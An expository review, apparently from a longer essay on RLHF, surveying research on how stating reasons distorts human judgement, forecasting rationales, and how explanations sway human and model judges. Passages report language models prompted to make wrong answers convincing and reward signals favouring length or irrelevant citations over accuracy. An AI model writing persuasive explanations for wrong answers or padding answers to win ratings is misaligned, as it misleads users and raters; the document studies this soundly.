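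Kivetz (1999) notes in *Advances in Research on Mental Accounting and Reason-Based Choice* that "reasons" in this research include any factor or motive that affects a decision, even one the person cannot state or recognise. He also suggests that silent and stated reasons could have opposite effects. For example, a shopper thinking privately may reject a luxury as a waste of money, but buy it when given a chance to write a defence of the purchase.

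Simonson and Nowlis (2000), in *The role of explanations and need for uniqueness in consumer decision making*, found that the effect of explaining a decision depends on who is explaining it. They argue that people who must explain a decision start choosing between reasons instead of between options. In their experiments, buyers with a strong need to feel unique picked unconventional reasons and so made more unconventional choices, such as whether to switch to a brand on sale. Concern about being evaluated didn't cause this, and evaluation by others worked against it by encouraging people to conform. Being asked for a reason can thus affect a choice differently from being judged on it. If raters differed in the reasons they liked to give, some of the resulting distortion would cancel out when a reward model combined their choices.

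### Does listing reasons make judgement worse?

The results so far don't show that anyone chose wrongly, because which beer is best is a matter of taste. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tried to supply a standard by comparing students' judgments with experts'. In their first study, 49 students tasted and rated five strawberry jams, which the researchers had chosen to cover a range of quality as judged by trained tasters. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote down why they had chosen their university major.

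Psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks discuss the results in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. The students' ranking of the jams correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 for students who had written about their major and 0.11 for those who had analysed their reasons. Squaring these correlations shows that the rankings shared about 30% and 1% of their variation, respectively. The drop is large, but a ranking of five jams is a coarse measure and the groups were small.

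In the second study, 243 students chose between college courses, and the researchers compared their choices with student evaluations of the courses, which served as the expert opinion. Some students analysed their reasons, while others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched the evaluations less closely than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler argue that analysing reasons drew attention to poor criteria, whereas rating every attribute made judgements more moderate, so that the courses seemed more alike. If the result for rating every attribute carried over to RLHF, it would count against Coyne's suggestion that raters judge each quality of an answer separately.

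Sports predictions can be checked against results. In an article on basketball betting for the magazine *Significance*, Tom Adams describes an experiment by Halberstadt and Levine (1999). Self-described basketball experts predicted the eight games in one round of the American college tournament, in 1995 or 1996. One group analysed each game and listed three reasons for its prediction. The other was told to go with gut feeling and avoid analysis. The first group got 65.2% of games right and the second 70.4%, a statistically significant difference of about 0.4 of a game out of eight. Always backing the betting market's favourite would have got 78.1% right.

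This is the most relevant of the accuracy experiments because the game results showed who was right. But both groups received instructions, and no third group made predictions without them. The gap could mean that listing reasons made predictions less accurate, that relying on instinct made them more accurate, or some of each. Raters who choose the better of two answers have usually received neither instruction.

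*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) cites two other experiments with similar results, both using tasks with correct answers. People who described a face in words later remembered it less well, and people who tried to put their solutions to insight problems into words solved fewer of them. However, these subjects were describing memories or thoughts, not giving reasons for a preference.

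### How easily stated reasons could take over

Wilson and colleagues propose a mechanism close to overweighting as defined earlier. People often like something without knowing why. When asked for reasons, they come up with ones that are easy to recall and sound plausible but may not have caused the liking. They then adopt the attitude those reasons imply. A person who enjoys a Monet painting of a haystack might find it easiest to say that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject, and so start to like the painting less. In the two-feature model, this would raise the weight on the articulable feature and lower the weight on the other.

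The researchers tested the idea on 43 women at the University of Virginia. Each saw five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, including a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the women wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. The experimenter threw the reasons in the bin unread. The women then rated the posters. As a surprise, each could also take one home, and she chose it while alone in the room.

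Of the 21 women in the control group, 20 (95%) took a Monet or a Van Gogh, compared with 14 (64%) of the 22 who had listed reasons. The women who listed reasons gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it. For each art poster, they gave 1.59 reasons for liking it and 1.20 for disliking it. The attitude expressed in a woman's reasons had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ratings she then gave.

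An average of 25 days later, a researcher telephoned 40 of the women and asked how much they liked their poster, what they would sell it for, and whether they still had it, had hung it up and planned to keep it. Those who had listed reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied than those who had not. Wilson and colleagues think the reasons had faded by then and the women had gone back to judging posters in their usual way.

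That explanation fits only part of the data. The women who listed reasons and took a humorous poster were the least satisfied, as predicted, but there were only six of them. The fourteen who listed reasons and still took an art poster were also less satisfied, on average, than women in the control group who took one. Wilson and colleagues say there was no reason to expect this, since listing reasons had not changed the kind of poster these women took. With groups this small, the difference may be chance, or thinking about reasons may make people less satisfied with a choice even when it doesn't lead them to pick the wrong one.

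The reasons also may not have moved everyone in the same direction. If listing reasons had scrambled some women's preferences at random, average ratings would have fallen for the art posters and risen for the humorous ones, as they did. Some women would also have switched to a humorous poster. Random choice would have led 60% of the women to pick one, and 36% did. Wilson and colleagues checked whether each woman's ratings had bunched together and found that they hadn't, but scrambled ratings would be just as spread out. The lopsided count of reasons for the humorous posters is better evidence of a common shift. This matters for RLHF because a reward model trained on many raters would mostly pick up a shared shift.

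Wilson and colleagues expect the effect only when the reasons that come to mind conflict with the initial feeling. This would rarely happen with a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one and those are probably the real ones. Someone who likes a painting and wrongly credits its colours will go on liking it, because the mistaken reason is still favourable. Focusing on a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't disrupt attitudes in the same way.

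Checking whether a short program runs is probably close to the can-opener case. Comparing two long answers about tax law may be closer to the poster case, since the rater has an overall impression of which answer is sounder and a few visible features to mention.

In the poster study, listing reasons seemed to affect women less if they knew more about art. On a nine-point scale, women who had taken few art courses rated the art posters 7.4 in the control group and 5.6 after listing reasons, and rated the humorous posters 3.6 and 6.1. Women who had taken more courses rated the art posters about the same in both conditions (6.3 and 6.5), and their ratings of the humorous posters differed less (4.2 and 5.0). The difference between the two groups of women did not reach statistical significance, but an earlier study of political attitudes had found the same pattern.

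Studies of basketball predictions give less reason to trust knowledge. In Halberstadt and Levine's experiment, the people whose predictions suffered were self-described experts. Adams also reports a study by Kiesler and colleagues in which accuracy at picking winners rose and then fell as scores on a basketball quiz increased, with the most knowledgeable people doing worst. Their stated reasons suggested that they relied on specific knowledge about the teams and neglected base rates, such as how often each team had been winning.

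That explanation differs from the one for posters. "They have won more games" is a good reason and a very easy one to state. If experts neglected it, they were favouring interesting details over a dull statistic, although both could be put into words. Listing reasons can therefore lower accuracy even when anybody could name the most predictive feature. If the same applies to raters, they could prefer an answer full of specific facts to one based on a plain average, although either would be easy to defend.

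### How well the findings hold up

Expert opinion is a doubtful standard for jam. Wilson and colleagues themselves ask what harm there is in preferring a different brand from the experts, as long as people are happy with their choice. They ran the poster study partly to answer this objection, using people's own later satisfaction as the standard. The jam result can't show a loss of accuracy in the strict sense, because agreeing with experts about jam is closer to matching a community's taste than to getting a fact right. The objection has less force on factual questions.

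Newell and Shanks make two further criticisms of the jam study. Students who had written favourable things about a jam may have felt they ought to rate it highly in case the researchers checked for consistency. Also, most students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they had to rely on memory and may have favoured whatever was easiest to recall. In an early version of the experiment, five students wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and their rankings agreed better with the experts', but five students are too few to support a conclusion.

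The poster study partly addresses both criticisms. The women could see the posters while they wrote, so they didn't have to rely on memory. The experimenter discarded their reasons and collected their ratings anonymously, so they had less reason to try to look consistent to others, although they may still have wanted to be consistent in their own eyes. A rater comparing answers on a screen is in much the same position, because the text is still there to check.

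Newell and Shanks also object to the popular lesson that people should think less. That lesson came partly from separate research in which a period of distraction supposedly let the unconscious mind make better choices. In an early experiment, 60% of people chose the best of four fictional cars after solving anagrams, against 25% of those who had deliberated. The deliberators had to work from memory, and the experimenters had decided what counted as best, in some studies treating cupholders as no less important than fuel economy. A later experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage for distraction, and about 60% chose the best option under every condition. This result doesn't refute the jam and poster results, since nobody in the experiment had to list reasons, but it removes one ground for believing that deliberation generally makes choices worse.

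Newell and Shanks add that trained tasters can say what is good about a jam because they have learned a vocabulary for it. Which features are easy to state therefore depends partly on the rater. A mathematician can name the flaw in a proof that a layperson finds vaguely unconvincing. Hiring experts could therefore make the easily stated features overlap more with the predictive ones, though the basketball results suggest that it won't always do so.

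The attraction effect has been hard to reproduce outside stylised experiments. Most experiments on it describe each option with two numbers, such as a picture-quality score and a price. In *The Limits of Attraction*, marketing researchers point out that people buying a television usually look at the screens in a shop. They knew of only five studies that had found the effect with options that weren't highly stylised, two of them by Simonson and Tversky, and could not replicate any of the five. Simonson does cite experiments in which the effect appeared when people played their chosen gambles for real money, so it is not simply a product of low stakes, but those gambles were still described by pairs of numbers. Raters read whole answers, which are more like televisions in a shop. When they see only two answers, there is also no third one to produce the effect.

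In another experiment that influenced the theory of reason-based choice, Shafir (1993) asked some people which of two options to choose and others which to reject. One option was average and the other had both striking strengths and striking weaknesses. He argued that people look for strengths when choosing and for weaknesses when rejecting, so they would tend to name the second option in answer to either question. *Accentuation and compatibility* (2021) notes that Many Labs 2, a large project to repeat well-known psychology experiments, re-ran part of one of Shafir's eight scenarios and found no support for his account.

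### When accountability helps

Having to answer to other people can also improve judgement. Simonson cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who argued that people think more thoroughly when they are accountable to an audience whose views they don't know, because they criticise their own thinking in advance. Tetlock found that accountable people were less prone to overconfidence and to primacy effects, in which early information counts for too much. They were also less likely to attribute behaviour to a person's character when circumstances explained it. But Simonson also cites a study by Adelberg and Batson (1978) in which concern about others' reactions led to worse decisions.

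The two sets of results are compatible. Overconfidence and primacy are errors that people can reduce by thinking longer. Simonson's students took longer when they expected to justify their choices, an average of 25.7 minutes against 23.0, but some of the extra thought apparently went into predicting the audience's reaction. When the $2.80 beer was clearly better than a third one, its share was 20 points higher among students who expected an evaluation than among those promised confidentiality. When the $1.90 beer was the one clearly better than a third, the difference in its share was only 2 points. Simonson inferred that students expected the class to approve of quality. He concluded that accountable people think in more complex ways but don't necessarily make better decisions.

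What people are accountable for probably matters too. They can be accountable for outcomes, such as the share of games they predict correctly, or for process, such as whether they looked up both teams' records first. Simonson's students only had to make a choice look sensible. They weren't strictly accountable for outcomes or process, because they would never drink the beer and the class had no standard of good method to apply. The basketball fans who listed reasons weren't accountable for process either, unless somebody was going to assess the reasons.

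A developer could hold raters accountable for outcomes by mixing in questions with known answers and paying for accuracy. Raters would then earn nothing by pointing to a broken link or a confident tone. That works only where the developer knows the answer, and raters might be more careful only on questions that looked like tests. Process accountability could cover the remaining questions, for example by requiring raters to open every link or redo every sum. The checker would have to judge what raters did, not how convincing their explanations sound. Simonson cites a suggestion by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein that people sometimes think better of a decision with a shallow, nice-sounding rationale than of one based on thorough analysis. A supervisor who did so would again favour easily stated reasons. Experiments on judging other people's explanations can test this possibility more directly.

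### Raters who only click

The experiments on accuracy compare people who give reasons with people who don't. Many raters of AI answers give no reasons and simply click on one of two answers. They resemble the control groups in the jam and poster studies, which did better than the groups that gave reasons. Taken at face value, these results support the usual practice of collecting choices without reasons. They suggest that asking raters to write a reason first, as developers have tried, could make their choices worse.

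There is less evidence that people favour easily stated reasons when nobody asks for any. It comes mainly from the part of the attraction effect that remained when choices were confidential, and that effect may depend on options being described by a few numbers. Simonson's explanation is that people also want to justify choices to themselves. This is plausible for raters, who may think of a reason before they click, but an experiment that varies only whether people must give reasons to others can't measure how much they justify choices to themselves.

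Some raters who only click also know that someone is checking. In this respect InstructGPT's raters, whom the researchers had selected partly for agreeing with them, were closer to Simonson's students who expected an evaluation. But those students didn't know what the class would like, whereas raters learn some of what the developer wants from written instructions. Simonson expects that knowing an evaluator's preferences would usually override the pull of a convenient reason. An accountable rater has a motive to look for accuracy if the instructions ask for it, but has ready-made reasons if they list visible qualities such as structure and citations.

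The timing of a request for reasons may matter too. In the jam, poster and basketball studies, people gave their reasons before or while deciding, so the reasons could change the decision. Comments requested after a rater has chosen can't change that choice, but they may be unreliable. Johansson and colleagues (2013) asked people which of two faces they found more attractive and sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other one. People detected no more than a third of the swaps, and often endorsed the face they had rejected. A rater's comment that an answer won because it was well sourced might similarly be an explanation made up afterwards, and training on such comments could teach a model to give sources more weight than the rater did when choosing.

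## Judging an answer by its explanation when the truth is known

Forecasting tournaments can test whether people can tell a sound explanation from one that merely reads well. Entrants estimate how likely an event is, and many also write a rationale, a short statement of their reasons. Other people can rate the rationale right away, and the outcome later shows how good the forecast was. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, analysed 55,463 forecasts with rationales from a 2011–2015 tournament on world affairs. Each forecast gave the probability of a yes-or-no event, and the median rationale was 35 words long.

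### Scoring forecasts and reasons

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. One forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-country talks with North Korea would resume before 2014. That forecast scores 0.0004 if the talks don't resume and 0.9604 if they do. Because some questions are much easier than others, the researchers compared each forecast with the median of the previous eleven forecasts by other people on the same question. If that median was 10% and the talks didn't resume, the median scored 0.01 and the forecaster beat it by 0.0096. They also calculated each forecaster's average accuracy per season, for those who had given rationales on at least ten questions.

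They then described 60 patterns of reasoning and predicted how each would relate to accuracy. For example, they expected "Statistical Reasoning", such as working out how often similar events have happened, to go with accurate forecasts. They expected "Extreme Confidence", such as stating flatly that something will happen, to go with inaccurate ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, read each question, forecast and rationale, and scored every pattern 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present. LASSO, a regression method, combined these scores into a single composite, using the weights that best predicted accuracy and dropping patterns that added little. Of the 50 patterns common enough to analyse, it kept 19 in the formula for single forecasts.

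The composite had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with people's accuracy over a season. The first correlation is low partly because of luck. An event with a true probability of 10% happens one time in ten, and then an excellent forecast scores badly. Among forecasters with a track record, the composite predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than their results from the previous season did (0.16 against 0.13), but those past results predicted accuracy over a whole season better (0.70 against 0.55).

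Written reasons therefore carry information about who is right, but they mostly help to identify bad forecasts. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score, accuracy rose steeply across the lowest three groups and only slightly across the other six. If the same is true of AI answers, raters comparing two competent answers may learn little from the reasons, however well they weigh them.

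### What readers rewarded

In the tournament's last season, forecasters on a separate platform read some of the rationales as tips and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5. The scale referred to a checklist from the tournament's training, which included comparing similar past cases and considering other perspectives. Karvetski and colleagues used 58,104 of these ratings, covering 5,190 rationales. They repeated the analysis on 42,809 rationales from a later study, in which readers rated how helpful each one was for updating their own forecasts.

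| Correlation with accuracy | Readers' average rating | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single forecasts | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Tournament, forecasters over a season | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Later study, single forecasts | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Later study, forecasters over all their questions | 0.33 | 0.46 |

In the tournament, readers' ratings were only weakly related to the accuracy of single forecasts. They were much more closely related to length, with a correlation of 0.62 between ratings and the square root of the word count, although length had almost no relation to accuracy (−0.03). The difference between ratings and composite over a season is based on only 141 forecasters and could be due to chance.

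Readers generally gave higher ratings to patterns of reasoning that went with accuracy, such as reliance on facts, and lower ratings to those that went with inaccuracy, such as reliance on gut feeling. But they misjudged how much each pattern should count. The researchers fitted one regression to the ratings and another to accuracy, using the same patterns plus length. Length had the largest weight for ratings but a small negative weight for accuracy. Extreme confidence had the largest weight for accuracy, which was negative, but almost no weight for ratings. Across all the features, the correlation between the two sets of weights was only 0.06.

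These regressions estimate something close to the weights w and v in the two-feature model, where the gain in quality at a given distance from the starting model is proportional to the correlation between reward and quality. Training on the tournament ratings would therefore produce about 30% of the gain from training on the composite (correlations of 0.07 and 0.23). Accuracy would still rise, but length would rise about nine times as much, with both measured in standard deviations. This calculation assumes that training only makes existing kinds of rationale more or less common, each with its usual accuracy. A model could instead learn to write longer rationales for the same forecasts, which would raise its ratings without making it more accurate.

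The data show the misweighting more clearly than its cause. Readers gave facts more weight than their separate contribution to accuracy justified, and "it gives facts" is an easy reason to state. But "it's far too sure of itself" is just as easy to state, and readers largely ignored overconfidence. Length is easy to notice, though a reader who likes a long rationale would probably call it thorough. The checklist may have encouraged readers to favour length, since a longer rationale has room for more of the listed items. But it can't be the whole explanation, because length was also the feature most closely related to ratings in the later study (0.53), where readers judged helpfulness instead.

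### An uneven comparison

The composite had an advantage over the tournament's readers because GPT-4o saw each forecast along with its rationale, whereas the readers saw only the rationale. In the composite for single forecasts, the pattern with the largest positive weight was agreement between the forecast and its rationale. A reader who sees only the rationale can't notice, for example, that someone listed reasons why talks won't resume but gave a 60% chance that they will.

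The researchers also fitted the composite to accuracy, using the tournament's first three seasons to set the weights for the fourth. The readers had no such training, and they were rating usefulness rather than predicting accuracy. A rationale with good facts can be useful to a reader who draws a better conclusion from it than its writer did.

Schwartz et al. (2017), in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, compared forecasters' opinions of comments with whether the comments improved forecasts. Forecasters favoured comments that mentioned business dealings and material things, but these comments were no more useful in practice. Comments that improved forecasts tended to have more complex sentences, with more subordinate conjunctions (words such as "although"). Few readers would give sentence complexity as a reason for liking a comment, so it is a good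 candidate for a predictive feature that people can't easily put into words.

The later study is the strongest reason not to generalise from the 0.07. Its readers' ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the composite did. The composite was at a disadvantage because its weights came from the tournament, which had different questions and a different kind of forecast. Still, the readers' correlation of 0.19 is respectable given how much luck matters, and they achieved it while still favouring longer explanations. The composite remained better at identifying accurate forecasters.

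In the full tournament data, the length of a rationale was unrelated to the accuracy of the individual forecast, but people who wrote more on average were somewhat more accurate over a season (a correlation of 0.24). Preferring long rationales could therefore help someone choose whom to consult, but would be little use for choosing between two forecasts, which is closer to what RLHF raters do.

### Explanations for right and wrong answers

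A usefulness rating doesn't show whether an explanation changed anyone's mind. In *Explanations*, Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024) tested whether explanations changed listeners' answers to 15 finance questions that have a correct answer or one on which economists broadly agree. One question asked what happens to the buying power of savings that earn 2.5% a year while prices rise by 3%. Participants recorded over 6,900 spoken explanations of their answers, knowing that they could earn a bonus if a listener then answered correctly. For each question, listeners gave an answer, learned a speaker's answer and then answered again. On some questions, chosen at random, they also heard the speaker's explanation before answering again.

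The main results concern listeners whose first answer conflicted with the speaker's.

| | Learned only the speaker's answer | Also heard the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Listener was wrong and switched to the speaker's right answer | 42.8% | 55.8% |
| Listener was right and switched to the speaker's wrong answer | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Explanations helped true answers spread but didn't change how persuasive false ones were. Across all listeners, accuracy rose from 55.4% to 59.5% when they learned only the answer, and from 55.2% to 62.7% when they also heard the explanation. In their 2026 revision of *Explanations*, Graeber, Roth and Schesch describe the average improvement more cautiously, as "somewhat" better accuracy, but report the same contrast between true and false answers.

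This is evidence against the idea that people accept any answer that comes with a reason. Some wrong answers did have persuasive arguments. On whether actively managed funds earn more than passive ones after fees, 57.2% of explanations for the wrong answer argued that active funds can react quickly to the market. This argument was among the most effective, raising the share of listeners who adopted the wrong answer by more than 20 percentage points. But about 44% of explanations for wrong answers contained no argument or only irrelevant ones, and fewer than 5% contained a sound argument, compared with 56% of the explanations that listeners heard for right answers.

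The richness of an explanation influenced listeners more than its soundness did. Graeber and colleagues had GPT-4 score each explanation for richness, meaning how detailed, comprehensive, well structured and nuanced it was. Differences in richness accounted for about 60% of the contrast between truths and falsehoods, while differences in the quality of arguments accounted for at most a quarter. When an explanation was one standard deviation richer, the share of listeners who adopted the answer was 11.8 points higher. Explanations for right answers were richer by 0.76 standard deviations, so relying on richness usually led listeners towards the truth.

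That link probably depended on the speakers' knowledge and incentives. People who understand a financial question presumably have more to say about it, and the bonus gave speakers no reason to make an answer they doubted sound convincing. Graeber and colleagues warn that the link could reverse when speakers have an incentive to persuade, and note that conspiracy theories often come with very rich explanations. A language model can write a detailed, well-structured explanation for almost any answer, and RLHF rewards it for writing the kind that people prefer.

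### When a model writes the explanation

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) picked a second-best answer to each of 500 multiple-choice questions about common sense and told language models to convince readers that this wrong answer was correct. People's average rating of how convincing the wrong answers were rose from 2.96 to 3.53, on a scale from 1 to 5, after they read GPT-4's explanations. They rated the explanations 4.68 for factual correctness and 4.85 for fluency, so they saw little in either quality to suggest that the answers were wrong.

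The other models had much smaller effects, raising ratings by 0.06 for Claude and 0.10 for ChatGPT. Before anyone had seen an explanation, average ratings of the second-best answers ranged from 2.96 to 3.74 across the three sets, a wider gap than any explanation produced. People didn't rate explanations of the right answers, so the experiment can't show whether they became worse at telling right from wrong. They may have become more favourable to any answer that came with an argument.

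*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to commonsense questions were. It found that model-written rationales both for and against an answer shifted the ratings, even though people presumably need little help with such questions. An argument against an answer can also correct a mistake, which is part of the case for debate.

A cleaner test of overweighting uses a reason that sounds good but has no predictive value. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test. In it, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined an assessment of photographs with an assessment of the car's specifications. The researchers chose cases so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. Agreement therefore didn't predict accuracy, although "the photos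 and the specifications both point the same way" is an easy reason to give. People followed the advice more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong. Seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions.

Giving weight to agreement was reasonable, because two sources that agree are usually more reliable than two that don't. But people in the experiment relied on agreement where it was no longer a sign of reliability. Written explanations also made people follow the advice more often. The explanations improved accuracy too, but this can happen without better judgement, because people who more often follow advice that is usually right will tend to be more accurate.

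*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people rely more on an AI system's predictions, but didn't make their decisions more accurate or their confidence better matched to their accuracy. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw a persuasive explanation than when they saw a neutral one or only the prediction.

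People told right answers from wrong ones better in the finance experiment than in these experiments, and the difference may be due more to who wrote the explanations than to who read them. A confused person usually gives a confused explanation, so the listener has a reason to doubt the answer, but a model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

### The advice people liked best

For RLHF, it matters whether people prefer the explanations that help them most. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge whether 40 claims were true. For each claim, people gave a verdict, could ask for advice and could then change their verdict. The researchers wrote the advice in eight styles to imitate different ways an AI system might respond. Overall, advice raised accuracy from 56% to 72%.

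People ranked "Alternative Framing" above every other style. It surrounds the relevant evidence with related but distracting facts. For the claim that nitrogen was discovered in 1772, the advice described how Daniel Rutherford "called" nitrogen noxious air that year, and added details about combustion and breathing. One person praised the style for giving facts and context in a "quick and uncomplicated format". Accuracy rose by about 10 points with this style, but the gain was not statistically significant.

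The largest gains in accuracy came from "Scaffold Explanation", which goes through the reasoning step by step, and "Oracle", which states the key evidence directly. Sabouri and colleagues report a gain of about 22 points for Scaffold Explanation, but they are inconsistent about which of the two helped more. People ranked both styles in the middle. They gave a fairly low ranking to a style that mixed the evidence with absurdities, such as noble gases being "generous", although it raised accuracy by about 18 points. That advice was tiresome to read, but the jokes may have prompted people to check it.

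People learned after every claim whether they were right, so they had some chance to notice which styles helped them, but they apparently ranked the styles more by how quick and simple the advice felt than by how much it helped. Their confidence rose with every style, including those that didn't significantly improve accuracy.

The study is exploratory. Each style appeared with only five claims, always the same ones, so a style could have done well because its claims were easier to correct. The results also don't count against legibility. Step-by-step reasoning is about as easy to follow and check as advice can be, and it was among the most helpful styles, but people liked something else better.

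### When the judge is a model

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, both to evaluate other models and to supply feedback for training them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that can read both text and images. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. For each answer, the researchers varied only the explanation. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, on medical images, charts and pictures that tend to mislead models.

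| Explanation given with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

A plausible explanation reduced rejection of wrong answers by about 13 points, but it also reduced mistaken rejection of right answers by about 11. To separate the two effects, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones from how willing it is to accept an answer of either kind. The theory measures the ability to discriminate as

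d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. With the average shares in the table, d′ is about 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with plain ones. The researchers calculated it for each judge and found no clear average change. Willingness to accept, however, increased by about 0.4 standard deviations. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss the extra wrong answers getting through.

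Generic text that didn't support the answer made the judges slightly less willing to accept it, and an explanation taken from a different question made all 14 much less willing. Adding persuasive techniques to a plain justification had no further effect on average. The judges' own knowledge didn't fully protect them from being misled. On a separate set of easy questions, they got 93% right when answering for themselves, but persuasive explanations still lowered the share of deliberately wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

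Explanations affected the judges very differently. The eight open models, which had at most 32 billion parameters, rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often when the answers came with explanations. Two of the six proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected wrong answers more often when they were explained, although Luna accepted more of them on a different set of questions. On average, judges rejected more wrong answers when told to be conservative or to answer the question themselves first, but the effect depended on the model.

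Something similar happens with text alone. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, found that weak judges accepted more answers as correct when they could see the reasoning. Some accepted almost every answer on a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that reasoning can remain coherent after an early error. In one example, a model asked about the girl in a Green Day music video first connects the song with the wrong album, then reasons plausibly from there.

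How much this harms training depends on how the judge gives feedback. If the judge compares two answers that both have explanations, a general increase in its willingness to accept answers raises both scores equally and cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the judge marks answers one at a time, or only one of the two has an explanation, training can reward a model for adding plausible explanations without making its answers more accurate. Worse answers would gain an advantage over better ones only if their explanations were more convincing.

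None of this establishes how people would behave. Ajwani and colleagues had three language models rate explanations that people had already rated, and found no significant correlation between the models' ratings and people's for any quality they measured. Those models are now old, and the human ratings were inconsistent, which would weaken any correlation. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, rationales shifted people's and models' ratings in the same direction, but that doesn't mean the same explanations persuade both.

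The judges in the image experiment also accepted more than half of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, so many may have relied on the text because they couldn't read the image well. A person who can see that a bar on a chart stops at 40 has less reason to believe an explanation that puts it at 60. Most people would be worse than the models at reading a medical scan and might rely on the explanation even more.

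## What recorded preferences show about raters

Researchers can use the votes that train reward models to estimate w, the weights that raters gave to each feature of an answer in the two-feature model. To detect overweighting, they also need v, the weights that correctness would justify. Estimating v requires someone to check the answers, because the votes don't record whether they are correct.

### Reading weights off votes

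The usual method is the Bradley-Terry regression that also fits the simplest reward models. If each d is the difference between answers A and B on one feature, such as word count or number of citations, the researcher estimates the coefficients β in

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …))

Researchers usually put the differences on a common scale first so they can compare the coefficients. With a coefficient of 0.3, one extra unit of a feature multiplies an answer's odds of winning by e^0.3, or about 1.35. An answer that would otherwise win 50% of the time then wins 57% of the time.

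A coefficient describes how votes vary with one feature when the other features in the formula are equal, which doesn't prove that raters cared about that feature. If accurate answers tend to be long and nobody has measured accuracy, the coefficient for length combines the effects of both. This matters a great deal for understanding raters, but less for predicting what a reward model will learn, because a reward model fits the same votes and can learn the same correlations.

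### Citations that don't support the claim

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. Anyone could use its website to put a question to two anonymous AI models with web search, compare the answers side by side, and vote for one, call a tie or reject both. The site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes in seven weeks. The answers contained clickable citations, so people could check the sources before voting.

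People tended to vote for longer answers and those with more citations. To test whether it also mattered that the cited pages supported the claims, the researchers took about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request, such as looking up a fact or asking for a recommendation. A language model split each answer into claims, read the page cited for each one, and judged whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The researchers then added the number of claims in each category to the Bradley-Terry formula.

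| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning when one unit ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 57% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 57% |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | – |

The last column assumes that the two answers are otherwise evenly matched, and a unit is one step on the researchers' normalised scale.

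"It gives a source" is an easy reason to state, even when the source is irrelevant and so provides little or no evidence for the claim. Irrelevant citations counted for 96% as much as supporting ones, and the difference is too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. If people gave citations only the weight they deserve, irrelevant ones would have counted for much less. Bai and colleagues noticed a similar liking for broken links among paid crowdworkers, but here people were voting on answers to their own questions.

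Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational, and the result has several other possible explanations. Longer answers make more claims, so they tend to have more citations of every kind. Unless the regression controls for length, both citation coefficients could partly reflect a preference for longer answers. A system that reads many pages may also write better answers and cite more irrelevant pages. People could then be choosing these answers for their quality rather than their citations.

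The labels are another weak point. A language model assigned them, and "irrelevant" covered some near misses, such as a claim that went slightly beyond what the page said. A voter who clicked on such a link might reasonably have found it useful. The lack of a clear effect for contradicting citations could mean that voters noticed some of the contradictions, or that there were too few to show an effect.

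Other results from the site suggest that people didn't simply count links. Models that reason before answering cited fewer sources than similar models that don't, yet the three most successful models were all reasoning models, and each won over 60% of its contests on average. Answers citing Wikipedia did slightly worse than others with the same number of citations (a coefficient of −0.071). The researchers read some of the losing answers and found that they cited Wikipedia articles that were too broad for the question or out of date. The coefficient for length was also less than half as large when people wanted a single fact (0.156), which makes sense because a date or a name rarely needs many words.

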